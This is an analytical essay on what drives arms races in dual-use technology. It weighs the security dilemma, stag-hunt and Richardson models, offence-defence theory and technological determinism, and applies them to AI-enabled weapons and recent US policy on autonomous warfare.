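# What drives arms races in dual-use technology: the security dilemma, technological determinism and AI-enabled weapons

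## Arms races, dual-use technology and the question of cause

In an arms race, rival states build up their armed forces in response to each other, faster than they ordinarily renew their equipment. The usual examples are the competition between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War and the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, report that scholars still disagree about whether the pressure that causes arms races comes from abroad or from home, and consider arms races poorly understood in theory.

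Suppose two rivals both build drones that can find and attack targets on their own. Explanations of arms races disagree about why. Each rival may be building them because it fears the other. Or the drones may have become possible, and cheap enough that any competent army would want them. Or a minister, a manufacturer or an air force looking for a new role may have persuaded the government that it had no choice.

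Recent American policy offers evidence for all of these. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build autonomous and robotic systems and provide them across the armed forces. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, Hegseth gave a technological explanation for the spread of low-cost precision weapons, crediting "cheap compute" and commercial manufacturing, among other things. The same article points to friction with China over AI and to the war in Ukraine, where drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties. Lawfare records that on another occasion Hegseth ordered AI into a variety of military systems on the ground that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines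 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by the end of November the new command had a project leadership issuing near-term deadlines, so some officials' jobs now depended on it too.

### What turns a build-up into a race

A definition of "arms race" has to distinguish racing from the routine retirement and modernisation of military equipment. The two look so similar that, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, scholars have written whole books on arms races without defining the term.

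The political scientist Michael Wallace set out one of the stricter definitions of an arms race in 1979, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security uses it as his standard in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Under this definition, two or more states must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and they must do so because they are competing with each other. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities and foreign policies that depend heavily on each other. By Wallace's figures, military budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent, sometimes by 20 or 25. A budget growing at 4 to 5 per cent takes some 14 to 18 years to double, compared with about seven years at 10 per cent and just over three at 25 per cent.

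An outsider can try to measure pace, though this is difficult when the spending goes on software rather than ships. Scharre, making a crude estimate in 2021, thought that military AI fell well short of the pace of an arms race. It is harder to test whether one state is responding to another. Two navies may order new frigates in the same year because both bought their last ones thirty years earlier, and a graph of their budgets would look just like a race. Nioutsikos, who studies Greece and Turkey, argues that the difference lies in motivation, and attributes the stalemate in research on the two countries to the difficulty of capturing it. In a 1971 article, reproduced in part in Perlego's *The Arms Race*, the strategist Colin Gray wrote that it is extremely difficult in practice to tell decisions aimed at a rival from decisions taken mainly for domestic reasons.

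Wallace's definition also excludes growth that comes from domestic forces unconnected with the rivalry. If two governments doubled their budgets at the same moment because their own arms manufacturers had lobbied well, Wallace would not call it an arms race. Anyone who uses this definition to ask what causes arms races will conclude that rivalry does, because cases with only other causes have already been excluded. Samuel Huntington's 1958 definition was looser and allowed for conflicting aims as well as mutual fear. It seems better to start from the fact that rivals often acquire similar weapons at about the same time, and to ask in each case whether each was responding to the other.

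### Technology with two uses

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. EUR-Lex, the European Union's public database of legislation, similarly defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, that can be used for both civil and military purposes. The category is very wide. The examples in Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items*, a Luxembourg government guide for exporters, include computers above a certain capacity and naturally occurring virus strains such as Ebola.

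Rockets are the classic case of dual-use technology. A long-range missile can throw a two-ton warhead at about 20,000 kilometres an hour. If engineers change its guidance system and cut the load to about one ton, it can reach the 28,000 kilometres an hour needed to put a satellite into orbit. According to DW's *A shared history*, these converted missiles were the only launchers available in the early years of spaceflight. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on its first intercontinental missile, which it was still testing.

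Biotechnology is also dual-use, but its military uses are harder to spot than a rocket on a launch pad. Cross and Carus point out that research on a biological weapon is almost indistinguishable from legitimate civilian science. A laboratory that studies a pathogen to make a vaccine needs much of the same knowledge as one that studies it to make a weapon.

In AI, the third example, the civilian side leads. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) stresses that armed forces developed most of the major military technologies of the past, whereas commercial firms drive AI and depend on a global supply chain to build it. An army that wants AI has to adapt what the market produces, and its rival has to do the same, often with similar products.

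Cross and Carus note that past arms races involved large weapons that were difficult to disguise and easy to tell from anything civilian. Dual-use technologies differ widely in how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use and in how deeply the civilian economy relies on them, so a theory developed around battleships and missiles may not apply to all of them.

### Anarchy

Rivals could in principle agree to forgo a weapon, but such agreements are fragile because no authority above states has the power to make them keep their promises. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. A company can ask a court to enforce a contract, but states must ultimately enforce their treaties themselves.

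Scharre explains the difference by comparison with financial markets. Trading firms compete on speed, using programs that buy and sell within milliseconds, and this automation has contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices suddenly lurch up or down. A firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. Regulators, however, can slow everyone at once, and have done so with circuit breakers, which halt trading for a set period when prices move too fast. Armies that automate to keep up with one another face a similar pressure but have no regulator, so any restraint has to come from the states themselves.

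At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in September 2026, the United States and Russia had a large influence on the draft rules, which were supposed to restrain them. The two states pressed for changes for some 15 hours on the last day. The draft lost, among other things, its requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that recounts reporting by *The Washington Post*.

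Anarchy cannot fully explain any particular race, though, because it is always present. France and Britain live under it as much as the United States and China do, yet they do not arm against each other. Anarchy explains why states cannot fully rely on a rival's promises. It does not by itself explain why two particular states are rivals, or why they compete in drones and not in something else.

### What counts as an AI-enabled weapon

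An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a system that directs weapons, in which AI performs tasks such as finding, choosing or engaging targets. The clearest example is an autonomous weapon that uses AI. In a 2012 directive, reported at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States first defined autonomous weapon systems as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The Congressional Research Service (2026) finds that international forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, regards the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical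 gap in the Pentagon's own push to put AI into weapons.

Autonomy and AI are different things. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes a US official's remark, made when the 2023 directive came out, that not all autonomous weapon systems will incorporate AI. A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles has to fire faster than a sailor can react, and it can do this by following fixed rules. Conversely, a system may use AI for most of its tasks while a human still gives the order to fire.

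Systems that recommend or assign targets are of this second sort, and they may matter more than the drones. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that the American directive wrongly focuses on the munition. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) summarises their case: software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and sequences fire across hundreds of platforms already selects and engages targets in every functional sense. Their CSIS brief, *Defining Autonomy*, would treat that whole chain as a weapon system in its own right. The official definition may well change, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and officials were still revising it in September. The definition affects who appears to be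 racing, because a state with modest drones and excellent targeting software looks restrained if only the munition counts but well ahead if the software counts too.

AI that helps staff officers plan operations comes close to directing weapons and belongs under the same heading. AI that helps design weapons fits less well. Cross and Carus discuss the suggestion that AI could help someone design a biological weapon, which would itself contain no AI. This use of AI still belongs in the discussion, because a government that worries about its rival's AI may worry about it.

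In all of these uses AI is a component, so nobody can count it as the British Admiralty counted German battleships. Scharre says that AI is not a weapon and compares it to electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks. Meserole wrote in 2018 that versions of tanks, artillery, aircraft and submarines could already use AI to detect targets, and that it was also used in command centres and logistics.

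### Four accounts of the cause

The literature offers four competing accounts of why rivals arm, including the security dilemma and technological determinism. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Because no state can be certain of a rival's intentions, this can happen even if neither side wants a war. Technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and shapes war and society more than they shape it. Its strongest form, the technological imperative, holds that a weapon that can be built will be built.

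The other two accounts focus on people, and the first holds that insecurity is constructed. A technology becomes a threat, on this view, when politicians, experts or agencies present it as one and win their audience's support for exceptional measures. Lupovici (2021) applies this view to dual-use technologies in *The dual-use security dilemma and the social construction of insecurity*. The second account, based on institutions and interests, focuses on the armed services, laboratories, firms and advisers inside a state who want a weapon because it would bring them funding, advance their careers or serve their convictions.

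These accounts lead to different expectations about the drones. If fear of the rival is the main cause, a state should buy more when its rival does and less when its rival cuts back. If technology is the main cause, countries without a serious enemy should also be buying drones, starting at about the time they become affordable. If persuasion is the main cause, governments that face the same drone should react differently depending on who described it to them. If institutional interest is the main cause, the weapons should suit the habits of the service that buys them, whatever the enemy is doing.

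The causes are seldom so easy to separate in real cases, partly because one can set off another. Meserole argues that new technology aggravates the security dilemma by making states less certain how rivals will use it and how powerful it will become. Gray observed that a competitor probably cannot ignore a build-up merely because it believes the reasons for it are domestic, so weapons first built to benefit a shipyard may still alarm neighbouring states. Lupovici combines two of the accounts, arguing that those who name a threat mobilise support for measures against an opponent, whose response then fuels further insecurity. It is therefore more useful to ask how much each account explains, and in which cases, than to ask which one is true.

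The cause of an arms race matters in practice because a remedy that suits one cause can fail or backfire under another. Meserole recommends that the American and Chinese armed forces show new capabilities in public. He approves of a demonstration in which China's navy tested a fleet of more than 50 drones, because it reduced uncertainty about how China might use them. This is sensible advice if uncertainty drives the build-up. But if the build-up depends on officials who need to convince a legislature that it is losing a race, film of the drones would help them justify their next budget request.

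## The security dilemma: arming because intentions cannot be known

Meserole's advice to show new weapons in public assumes that states arm because they do not know what their rivals intend. John Herz, a German-born political scientist, named this predicament in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz thought it had arisen throughout history wherever groups of any kind, not only states, lived side by side under anarchy. Since no such group can ever feel entirely secure, the competition sustains itself in what Herz called a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

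Herbert Butterfield, a British historian, arrived at much the same idea at about the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture published in 1950, he observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, historians often find that both sides were partly in the right and that "a terrible predicament" had put them at cross-purposes.

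Herz and Butterfield explained the fear differently, as Booth and Wheeler (2008) show in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*. Herz thought it came from the division of the world into groups, where the choice was ultimately "kill or perish". Butterfield, in a book of 1951, attributed it to people's inability to see how their own peaceful measures might frighten others. Although people can learn to understand each other, Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen would overcome their mutual suspicion, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article on Herz's thought. Herz believed that superpowers that understood the security dilemma could moderate their rivalry, though after the Cold War he increasingly doubted that the United States would do so.

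Booth and Wheeler divide the dilemma into two decisions. A government must first interpret what its rival is doing, then choose whether to answer with threats or reassurance. Interpretation is hard because most weapons can be used for attack or defence, and because nobody can fully know what another country's leaders are thinking. George W. Bush's administration, for example, presented missile defence as a shield against limited attacks by states such as Iran and North Korea. Critics pointed out that the United States might one day use its own nuclear missiles to destroy most of an enemy's arsenal in a first strike, then use the shield to stop any missiles fired in retaliation.

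### The stag hunt

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its most common modern form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which begins with a story from Rousseau. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit, which he likes less than stag, and the others get nothing. In the international version, trapping the stag stands for mutual disarmament and chasing the rabbit for arming. Every state likes mutual restraint best, then being armed alone, then a world in which everyone arms, and likes being unarmed when others are armed least.

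Some numbers make the consequences easier to see. Each figure below is what one state gets, and the rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival refrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State refrains | 4 | 1 |
| State arms | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will refrain. Refraining then brings an average payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and arming brings 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Refraining is at least as good as arming only if 1 + 3p ≥ 2 + p, that is, if p is at least 0.5. Two states will therefore arm if each thinks the other will probably arm, even if both prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome.

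Now suppose that existing weapons favour attack. A state that refrains alone may lose territory, or its independence, before it can rearm, so its payoff drops from 1 to −2. Refraining now has an expected payoff of 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2, while arming still has one of 2 + p, so the threshold rises to 0.8. A 70 per cent chance that the other state will refrain, which was enough before, is no longer enough, even though neither state has become greedier or learned anything new about the other.

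Jervis thinks this fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else. He illustrates it with the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents and advocates disagreed about the payoff for refraining alone. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

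An advantage for offence can also raise the reward for arming alone, because an armed state could then seize what it wants. If that payoff rises from 3 to 3.5, the threshold rises to about 0.89. Once the payoff passes 4, the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma, in which arming is the better choice whatever the other side does, and restraint makes sense only if the two sides expect to meet repeatedly. A more destructive arms race lowers the threshold. If mutual arming is worth 0 instead of 2, because it is ruinous or likely to end in war, the threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.67.

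A state may arm even if it trusts its rival's motives. Suppose each state will refrain from arming only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the other will refrain. State A is 95 per cent sure that state B has no hostile intentions, but B puts the chance that A will refrain at only 70 per cent. B will therefore arm, and A can work this out, so it will arm too. A state that voices suspicion makes this outcome more likely, because it gives the other side reason to expect it to arm.

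Officials have ranked their options in this way. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but also no worse off, so the memorandum favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither side would build, and leaving out mutual restraint biases the choice towards arming.

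International politics is harsher than the stag hunt in some respects. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival that is content today may not be content in ten years. Many of the things that protect a state also threaten others, unlike window bars, which protect a house without threatening the neighbours. Britain between the world wars needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. The prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, assured the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, which may well have been true, but the assurance did not make Japan safer.

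### Offence, defence and the four worlds

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables, one of which is the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The balance has two aspects. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack, which mainly affects arms races. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, which mainly affects whether a crisis becomes a war. In 1914 Europe's armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation, so they rushed to attack. Its navies knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts would protect a fleet in harbour, so each prepared to defend itself.

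Geography affects the balance between attack and defense as much as technology. Oceans, rivers and mountains help defenders because an attacker can cross them only slowly and a few men at a time. Treaties can also make attack harder. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, so that each would find it hard to attack the other across the ocean.

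The other variable, offence-defence differentiation, is whether the forces that protect a state also allow it to attack. Fixed fortifications cannot occupy another state's territory. Russia built its railways with a broader gauge than its neighbours', which made supply harder for an invader and equally for a Russian army attacking its neighbours. Where such measures are available, a state can make itself safer without making others less safe, and its choice of weapons gives its neighbours some evidence of its aims. An advantage for defence only eases the security dilemma, but Jervis argues that clear differentiation nearly abolishes it.

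Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Arms races are likely, and peaceful states behave like aggressors. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it. | The dilemma exists, but states can probably find compatible policies. Example: most periods of history, when forts helped defenders but mobile armies stood behind them. |
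| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and peaceful states must watch for warning signs. Example (hypothetical): both superpowers rely on missile submarines that the other can easily find and sink. | Doubly stable. Example: both superpowers rely on missile submarines that the other cannot find. |

A land-based missile can hit the enemy's cities in retaliation, but it can also destroy missiles still in their silos, so each side has to worry when the other builds more. Submarine-launched missiles in the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were not suited to hunting other submarines. If both superpowers had relied on them, either could have built as many as it liked without obliging the other to respond. Destroying the other side's deterrent would have required anti-submarine forces, so a state could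 have shown good intentions by not buying them. The signal would still have been somewhat unclear, because the United States also wanted anti-submarine forces to protect its shipping in a long European war.

Before 1914, Europe's leaders believed that attack would win quickly, and they behaved as if they lived in the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds. But trenches and machine guns had given defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the leaders had understood this, they would have been living in the safest world, even with the same weapons, and Germany and France could both have made themselves secure behind strong defences.

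Recent formal work supports the importance of the balance. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, develops three models of increasing realism. In the simplest, states with fixed arsenals meet once. In the most elaborate, they meet repeatedly, choose how much to arm, and fight wars as a series of operations whose costs the model determines. Moving the balance from extreme defensive advantage to extreme offensive advantage makes the game switch from one equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, to another. Similarly, in the stag hunt, a state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 0.7 keeps refraining as the threshold rises towards 0.7, then abruptly arms.

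### How a race grows: Richardson's equations

The stag hunt has only two choices, arm or refrain, so it cannot show how far a race will go. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, had already described this with a pair of equations before Herz gave the dilemma its name. Let x and y be the armaments of two states. In the simplest case, where both states react alike, the equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

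dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which that state's armaments are growing. The term ky is the state's reaction to its rival's arms, and a larger k means a stronger reaction. The term −ax is the restraining effect of cost and fatigue, which grows with the state's own arsenal. The constant g stands for grievances or ambitions that would lead the state to arm even against an unarmed rival.

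A race settles when both rates reach zero. Because the two states are alike, x and y are then equal, and the equation becomes 0 = kx − ax + g, so x = g/(a − k). If a = 1 and g = 10 for both sides, each state settles at 10/0.5 = 20 when k = 0.5 and at 10/0.1 = 100 when k = 0.9. Less than doubling the sensitivity k therefore makes each arsenal five times as large. If k = 1.1, the formula gives −100, which is not a possible quantity of arms, and the race never settles. Both arsenals are still growing at a rate of 20 when each side has 100 units, and at a rate of 30 when each has 200.

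The result depends on whether k is smaller than a, and the offence-defence balance is one reason it might be. When defence has the advantage, Jervis notes, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival added. The rival then needs to add less still. With k = 0.5 and a = 1, if one side adds ten units, the other adds five, the first adds two and a half, and the exchange dies away. With k = 1.1, the replies would be 11, 12.1, 13.3 and so on. Jervis is not surprised that Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914, when statesmen believed that attack had the advantage and states adjusted their defence budgets sharply in response to each other.

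Richardson's equations cannot show whether a race began in fear or in ambition. Suppose that k is 0.5 for both states, but one has aggressive aims against its neighbour, which raise its g from 10 to 40. The ambitious state settles at 60 and the neighbour at 40, twice what the neighbour would have had against a state like itself. A graph of the two arsenals would show both rising together, much as it would if both states were only frightened. The model also leaves out strategy, since each state responds to the quantity of its rival's arms without considering their purpose.

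### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In the stag hunt, both states would be content with mutual restraint, but a revisionist state would not be. If it has a payoff of 6 for arming alone, because it wants its neighbour's territory, it will arm however much it trusts the neighbour. If the neighbour refrains in the hope of calming it, the neighbour ends up with −2. This is the deterrence model, in which restraint invites attack. In the spiral model, both sides would prefer restraint, but each frightens the other into arming.

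Policies that work in the spiral model backfire in the deterrence model, and vice versa. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a set of lecture notes, each model begins with a government that wrongly expects its policy to improve the other side's behaviour. In the spiral model, the government punishes a frightened rival, which becomes more hostile, and the government concludes that its punishment was too mild. In the deterrence model, the government makes concessions to an aggressor, which takes them as a sign of weakness, demands more and may later dismiss a real warning.

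Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, links the spiral model to the First World War and the deterrence model to the Second, though he thinks each fits only roughly. War with Hitler would have come even if both sides had read each other correctly, because both preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required. Britain did misread Hitler, however, partly because of the idea of the security dilemma. Many in Britain believed the war of 1914 had been an avoidable mistake, so they treated Germany as an insecure state with legitimate grievances. Jervis (1978) wrote that a policy well designed for a peaceful Germany "helped destroy Europe".

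Arguments over the two models are mostly about the intentions of a particular state, which are hard to establish. Jervis reports that governments have resorted to asking on several occasions. British officials often discussed asking Hitler what he wanted, and the United States did ask Stalin shortly after the Second World War.

Steady escalation does not prove that a security dilemma is at work, because it may only be bringing an existing clash of aims into the open. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s as they exchanged threats, leading up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis does not count this as a spiral, because Japan chose to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States chose to fight rather than accept it. Historians have had the same argument about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet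 held that France and Britain had turned a minor quarrel into a war that nobody wanted. Geoffrey Blainey replied that they had been fighting for control of North America from the beginning, and that the early moves were small only because each side expected to win easily.

A government that is unsure of another state's intentions can still ask which conditions favour each model. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes suggest that firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because such a state will see any concession as weakness. A state that sincerely believes in its claims is less likely to see concessions this way, even if outsiders consider the claims baseless. Concessions are also more dangerous if the other state is strong, or if what it gains would help it to take more.

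Jervis suspects that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders with peaceful intentions assume that these are obvious, so they take a rival's alarm as evidence of guilt. At the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson recommended that any nation which felt threatened by it recall the biblical line that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Richard Perle, who later served as an assistant secretary of defense, once said that if there was doubt about Soviet intentions, the United States should build up its arms. If the Russians were aggressive it would need them, and if they were not it would only have wasted some money. This reasoning leaves out how the Russians would respond. In the stag hunt, if they were merely frightened, an American build-up would push them towards arming, and both countries would end up with a payoff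 of 2 when they could have had 4.

Better understanding would help in cases like these, but it cannot end every spiral. Another set of lecture notes, from MIT OpenCourseWare (2018), reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts that feed on misperception and separates these from the tragic spirals caused by security competition. States A and B in the earlier example armed because the consequences of being wrong about each other were too serious, even though neither had misjudged the other.

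### When arming is the right choice

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), the American political scientist Charles Glaser asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If the state's environment requires a build-up, arming is its best policy despite the risk of provoking war. A build-up that suits the environment badly leaves the state less secure than before. Glaser calls such arming suboptimal and argues that suboptimal races are the ones that make war unnecessarily likely.

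In an older debate, one school relies on the security dilemma to argue that arms races reduce security, while the other argues that arms increase security by strengthening deterrence. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser does not explicitly join either school, because he thinks each can be right in a suitable environment.

The stag hunt can show the difference between a rational arms race and a suboptimal one. Suppose a state puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 0.6. If attack really is easy, so that refraining alone is worth −2, the state should refrain only when that chance is above 0.8, so it is right to arm. If defence is strong and refraining alone is worth 1, the threshold falls to 0.5 and the state should refrain. A government that wrongly believes that attack is easy, as governments did before 1914, will arm in the second case too, and the resulting race is suboptimal.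 The environment is enough to explain a rational race, but explaining a suboptimal one requires looking inside the state for the source of the error, which may be a general's convictions or a ministry's interests.

Glaser (2012) calls it a grave mistake to judge a state's environment by power alone, meaning the resources that a state can turn into armed forces. Distance, especially across water, makes a state harder to attack. Nuclear weapons allow a state to deter a much richer and stronger adversary. The rival's motives matter too. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) says that the standard prescription for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it, whereas a government facing an insecure state must consider the security dilemma. His advice therefore depends on a government judging its rival's motives correctly, which is difficult in the first place.

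### Can anyone measure the balance?

The most common objection to this body of theory is that nobody can tell before a war whether offence or defence has the advantage. Jervis himself provides some of the best evidence for this. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, missiles that cost about $20,000 destroyed tanks worth half a million dollars, and early analyses concluded that defence was dominant again. Closer study cast doubt on this conclusion, and Jervis declined to give a firm judgement on conventional weapons. Statesmen had also misjudged the balance before both world wars.

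Telling offensive weapons from defensive ones is no easier. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the wars, said it depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, since they can only hit aircraft that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because they covered its advancing troops. Offensive realists, who believe that anarchy pushes states to gain power at each other's expense, add that the offense-defense balance has not varied much over time and that leaders in the same period have disagreed about what it was.

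Defenders of the theory reply that a weapon need not be purely offensive or defensive for the distinction to be useful. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, told sceptics at the disarmament talks that some weapons clearly belonged on one side or the other, even if no fine line could be drawn between them. Most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly useful to an attacker. Glaser similarly proposes comparing the balance when both sides have a weapon with the balance when neither does. Tanks favour the attacker by this test. Jervis points out that France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, but Germany would have needed them even if France had none, because it had no other way through the French lines.

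The reply is convincing for tanks and fortresses but less so for 1914, when governments acted on a false belief about the offence-defence balance. Jervis's account of the period preserves the theory by arguing that what matters is the balance as leaders perceive it. But technology then explains less, and the theory has to explain where such beliefs come from, which is the starting point for scholars who regard the dilemma as socially made. Offence-defence theory is better at explaining how governments act once they hold a belief about the balance than at predicting arms races from the weapons themselves.

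### Safety or power?

Another objection is that states want more than safety. The offensive realist John Mearsheimer argues that states can never be certain of each other's intentions, so a state should take any advantage it can gain over its rivals, because power is the only reliable protection. On this view, even a state that cares only about survival will behave much like a revisionist one, and states cannot escape the security dilemma. Booth and Wheeler call this reasoning fatalist, and quote a similar maxim from Barry Posen, that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible".

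Defensive realists such as Glaser accept that intentions are uncertain but deny that more power is therefore always worth having. Seeking it may frighten others into arming, and a state already protected by oceans or nuclear weapons gains little in return. Jervis estimated in 1978 that deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than one per cent of its national income, and that it could neutralise any Soviet attempt to gain a first-strike capability by spending much smaller sums on protecting its own forces. Neither he nor Herz claimed that the security dilemma explains every war. Nazi Germany was a revisionist state, so the deterrence model applies in that case.

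Much of this disagreement depends on the payoff in the stag hunt for refraining alone. If it is −2, a state can trust a rival that it believes is 80 per cent likely to refrain. If it is −100, because the state would cease to exist, the threshold rises to 99 per cent and no realistic amount of reassurance is enough. Mearsheimer's argument fits a small country with a strong neighbour and an open border much better than it fits the nuclear powers, each of which could still retaliate after a good deal of peacetime bad faith from the others.

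Whatever the right number is, it depends partly on the weapons available, which the theory takes as given. The theory can explain why two frightened states would both buy tanks, but not why tanks were available to buy.

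## Technological determinism: weapons that follow from what can be built

By 1914 industry could supply the petrol engine, caterpillar tracks and armour plate that a tank needs. Britain and France, which were allies, then developed tanks separately at about the same time. Neither was responding to the other, although both wanted a way across the same trenches. Technological determinists think cases like this suggest that the state of engineering explains more about which weapons appear, and when, than one state's fear of another does.

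### What determinists claim

Technological determinism covers several claims, and a person can accept one and reject the rest. One is that technology advances by its own logic, with each invention making the next possible in roughly the same order whoever governs. Another, the technological imperative, is that once a weapon is possible, somebody will build it. A third is that technology, once in use, determines how wars and societies turn out. A historian might believe that machine guns transformed war but that governments could have refused to buy them.

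The economist Robert Heilbroner's 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?*, reprinted in Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx's 1994 collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, argues that technology develops in a sequence. Heilbroner's evidence is that different people often make the same invention independently at about the same time, and that inventions seldom leap far ahead of their period. An inventor needs existing knowledge and an industry that can make the parts. Lin-Greenberg's MIT course slides, *Emerging Technology + International Security*, list the high temperatures and narrow tolerances needed in manufacturing among the early obstacles to the machine gun. So an army of 1700 could not have ordered a reliable one, even if it feared its neighbours.

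Heilbroner gave a qualified yes to the question in the title of "Do Machines Make History?" A steam mill needs a different workforce and different supervision from a hand mill, so the machine does shape the society around it. But Heilbroner thought this influence was strongest when capitalism had released technical change and governments had few means of guiding it. Relations between states are still rather like that, because no authority above them can guide technical change. Bolder forecasts of how machines would change society have fared badly. Karl Marx, for example, expected the railway to dissolve the Indian caste system, which still exists.

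Smith and Leo Marx distinguished "hard" determinism, which treats technology itself as the agent of change, from "soft" determinism, in which technology is powerful but operates within an economic, political and cultural setting. According to *Dilemmas of Determinism*, philosophers of technology were once among the keenest supporters of the view that technology drives history, while historians of technology went to great lengths to attack it. Few people now defend hard determinism, so the useful question about weapons is how strong the technological pressure to build them is and what it acts through.

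### Designers against designers

Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, gave a firsthand account of the technological imperative. He told a government hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead with it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked.

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, saw the same process over a longer period. He later held senior posts in the Pentagon and advised President Eisenhower. *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations* (1970) traces the origins of the anti-ballistic missile (ABM), which shoots down incoming warheads, and the MIRV, a missile whose several warheads can each strike a different target.

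In 1955, about a year after the United States began developing its first intercontinental missile, the Army asked Bell Telephone Laboratories whether anyone could shoot such a missile down. Bell concluded that radar, computers, rockets and nuclear explosives had become good enough to intercept simple warheads one at a time, and the Nike Zeus project began late in 1956. By early 1958 a Pentagon committee had worked out how an attacker could defeat such a defence with decoys, chaff or several warheads at once. American missile designers ignored missile defence at first, but by 1960 they took it seriously, partly because of evidence of Soviet work on it and partly because Nike Zeus was making progress.

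American missile designers first planned to send a group of warheads to a single target, like pellets from a shotgun. They soon found ways to aim each warhead separately. York explains that this made an attack more flexible and a defence harder, but he adds that because the work was complicated and expensive, it also gave engineers "a still better means of displaying their technological virtuosity". He concluded that the early work on missile defences and multiple-warhead missiles owed little to Soviet provocation. American missile designers were responding to a challenge from American designers of defences, and their response challenged the defence designers in turn.

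The Soviet Union mattered more at the next stage. By 1965 its ABM work had advanced enough for the United States to decide to deploy MIRVs. The American MIRV probably stimulated a Soviet programme, which American officials then cited as a reason to build the Safeguard ABM system. This is the kind of spiral Jervis described, but the contest that produced these weapons had begun inside one country.

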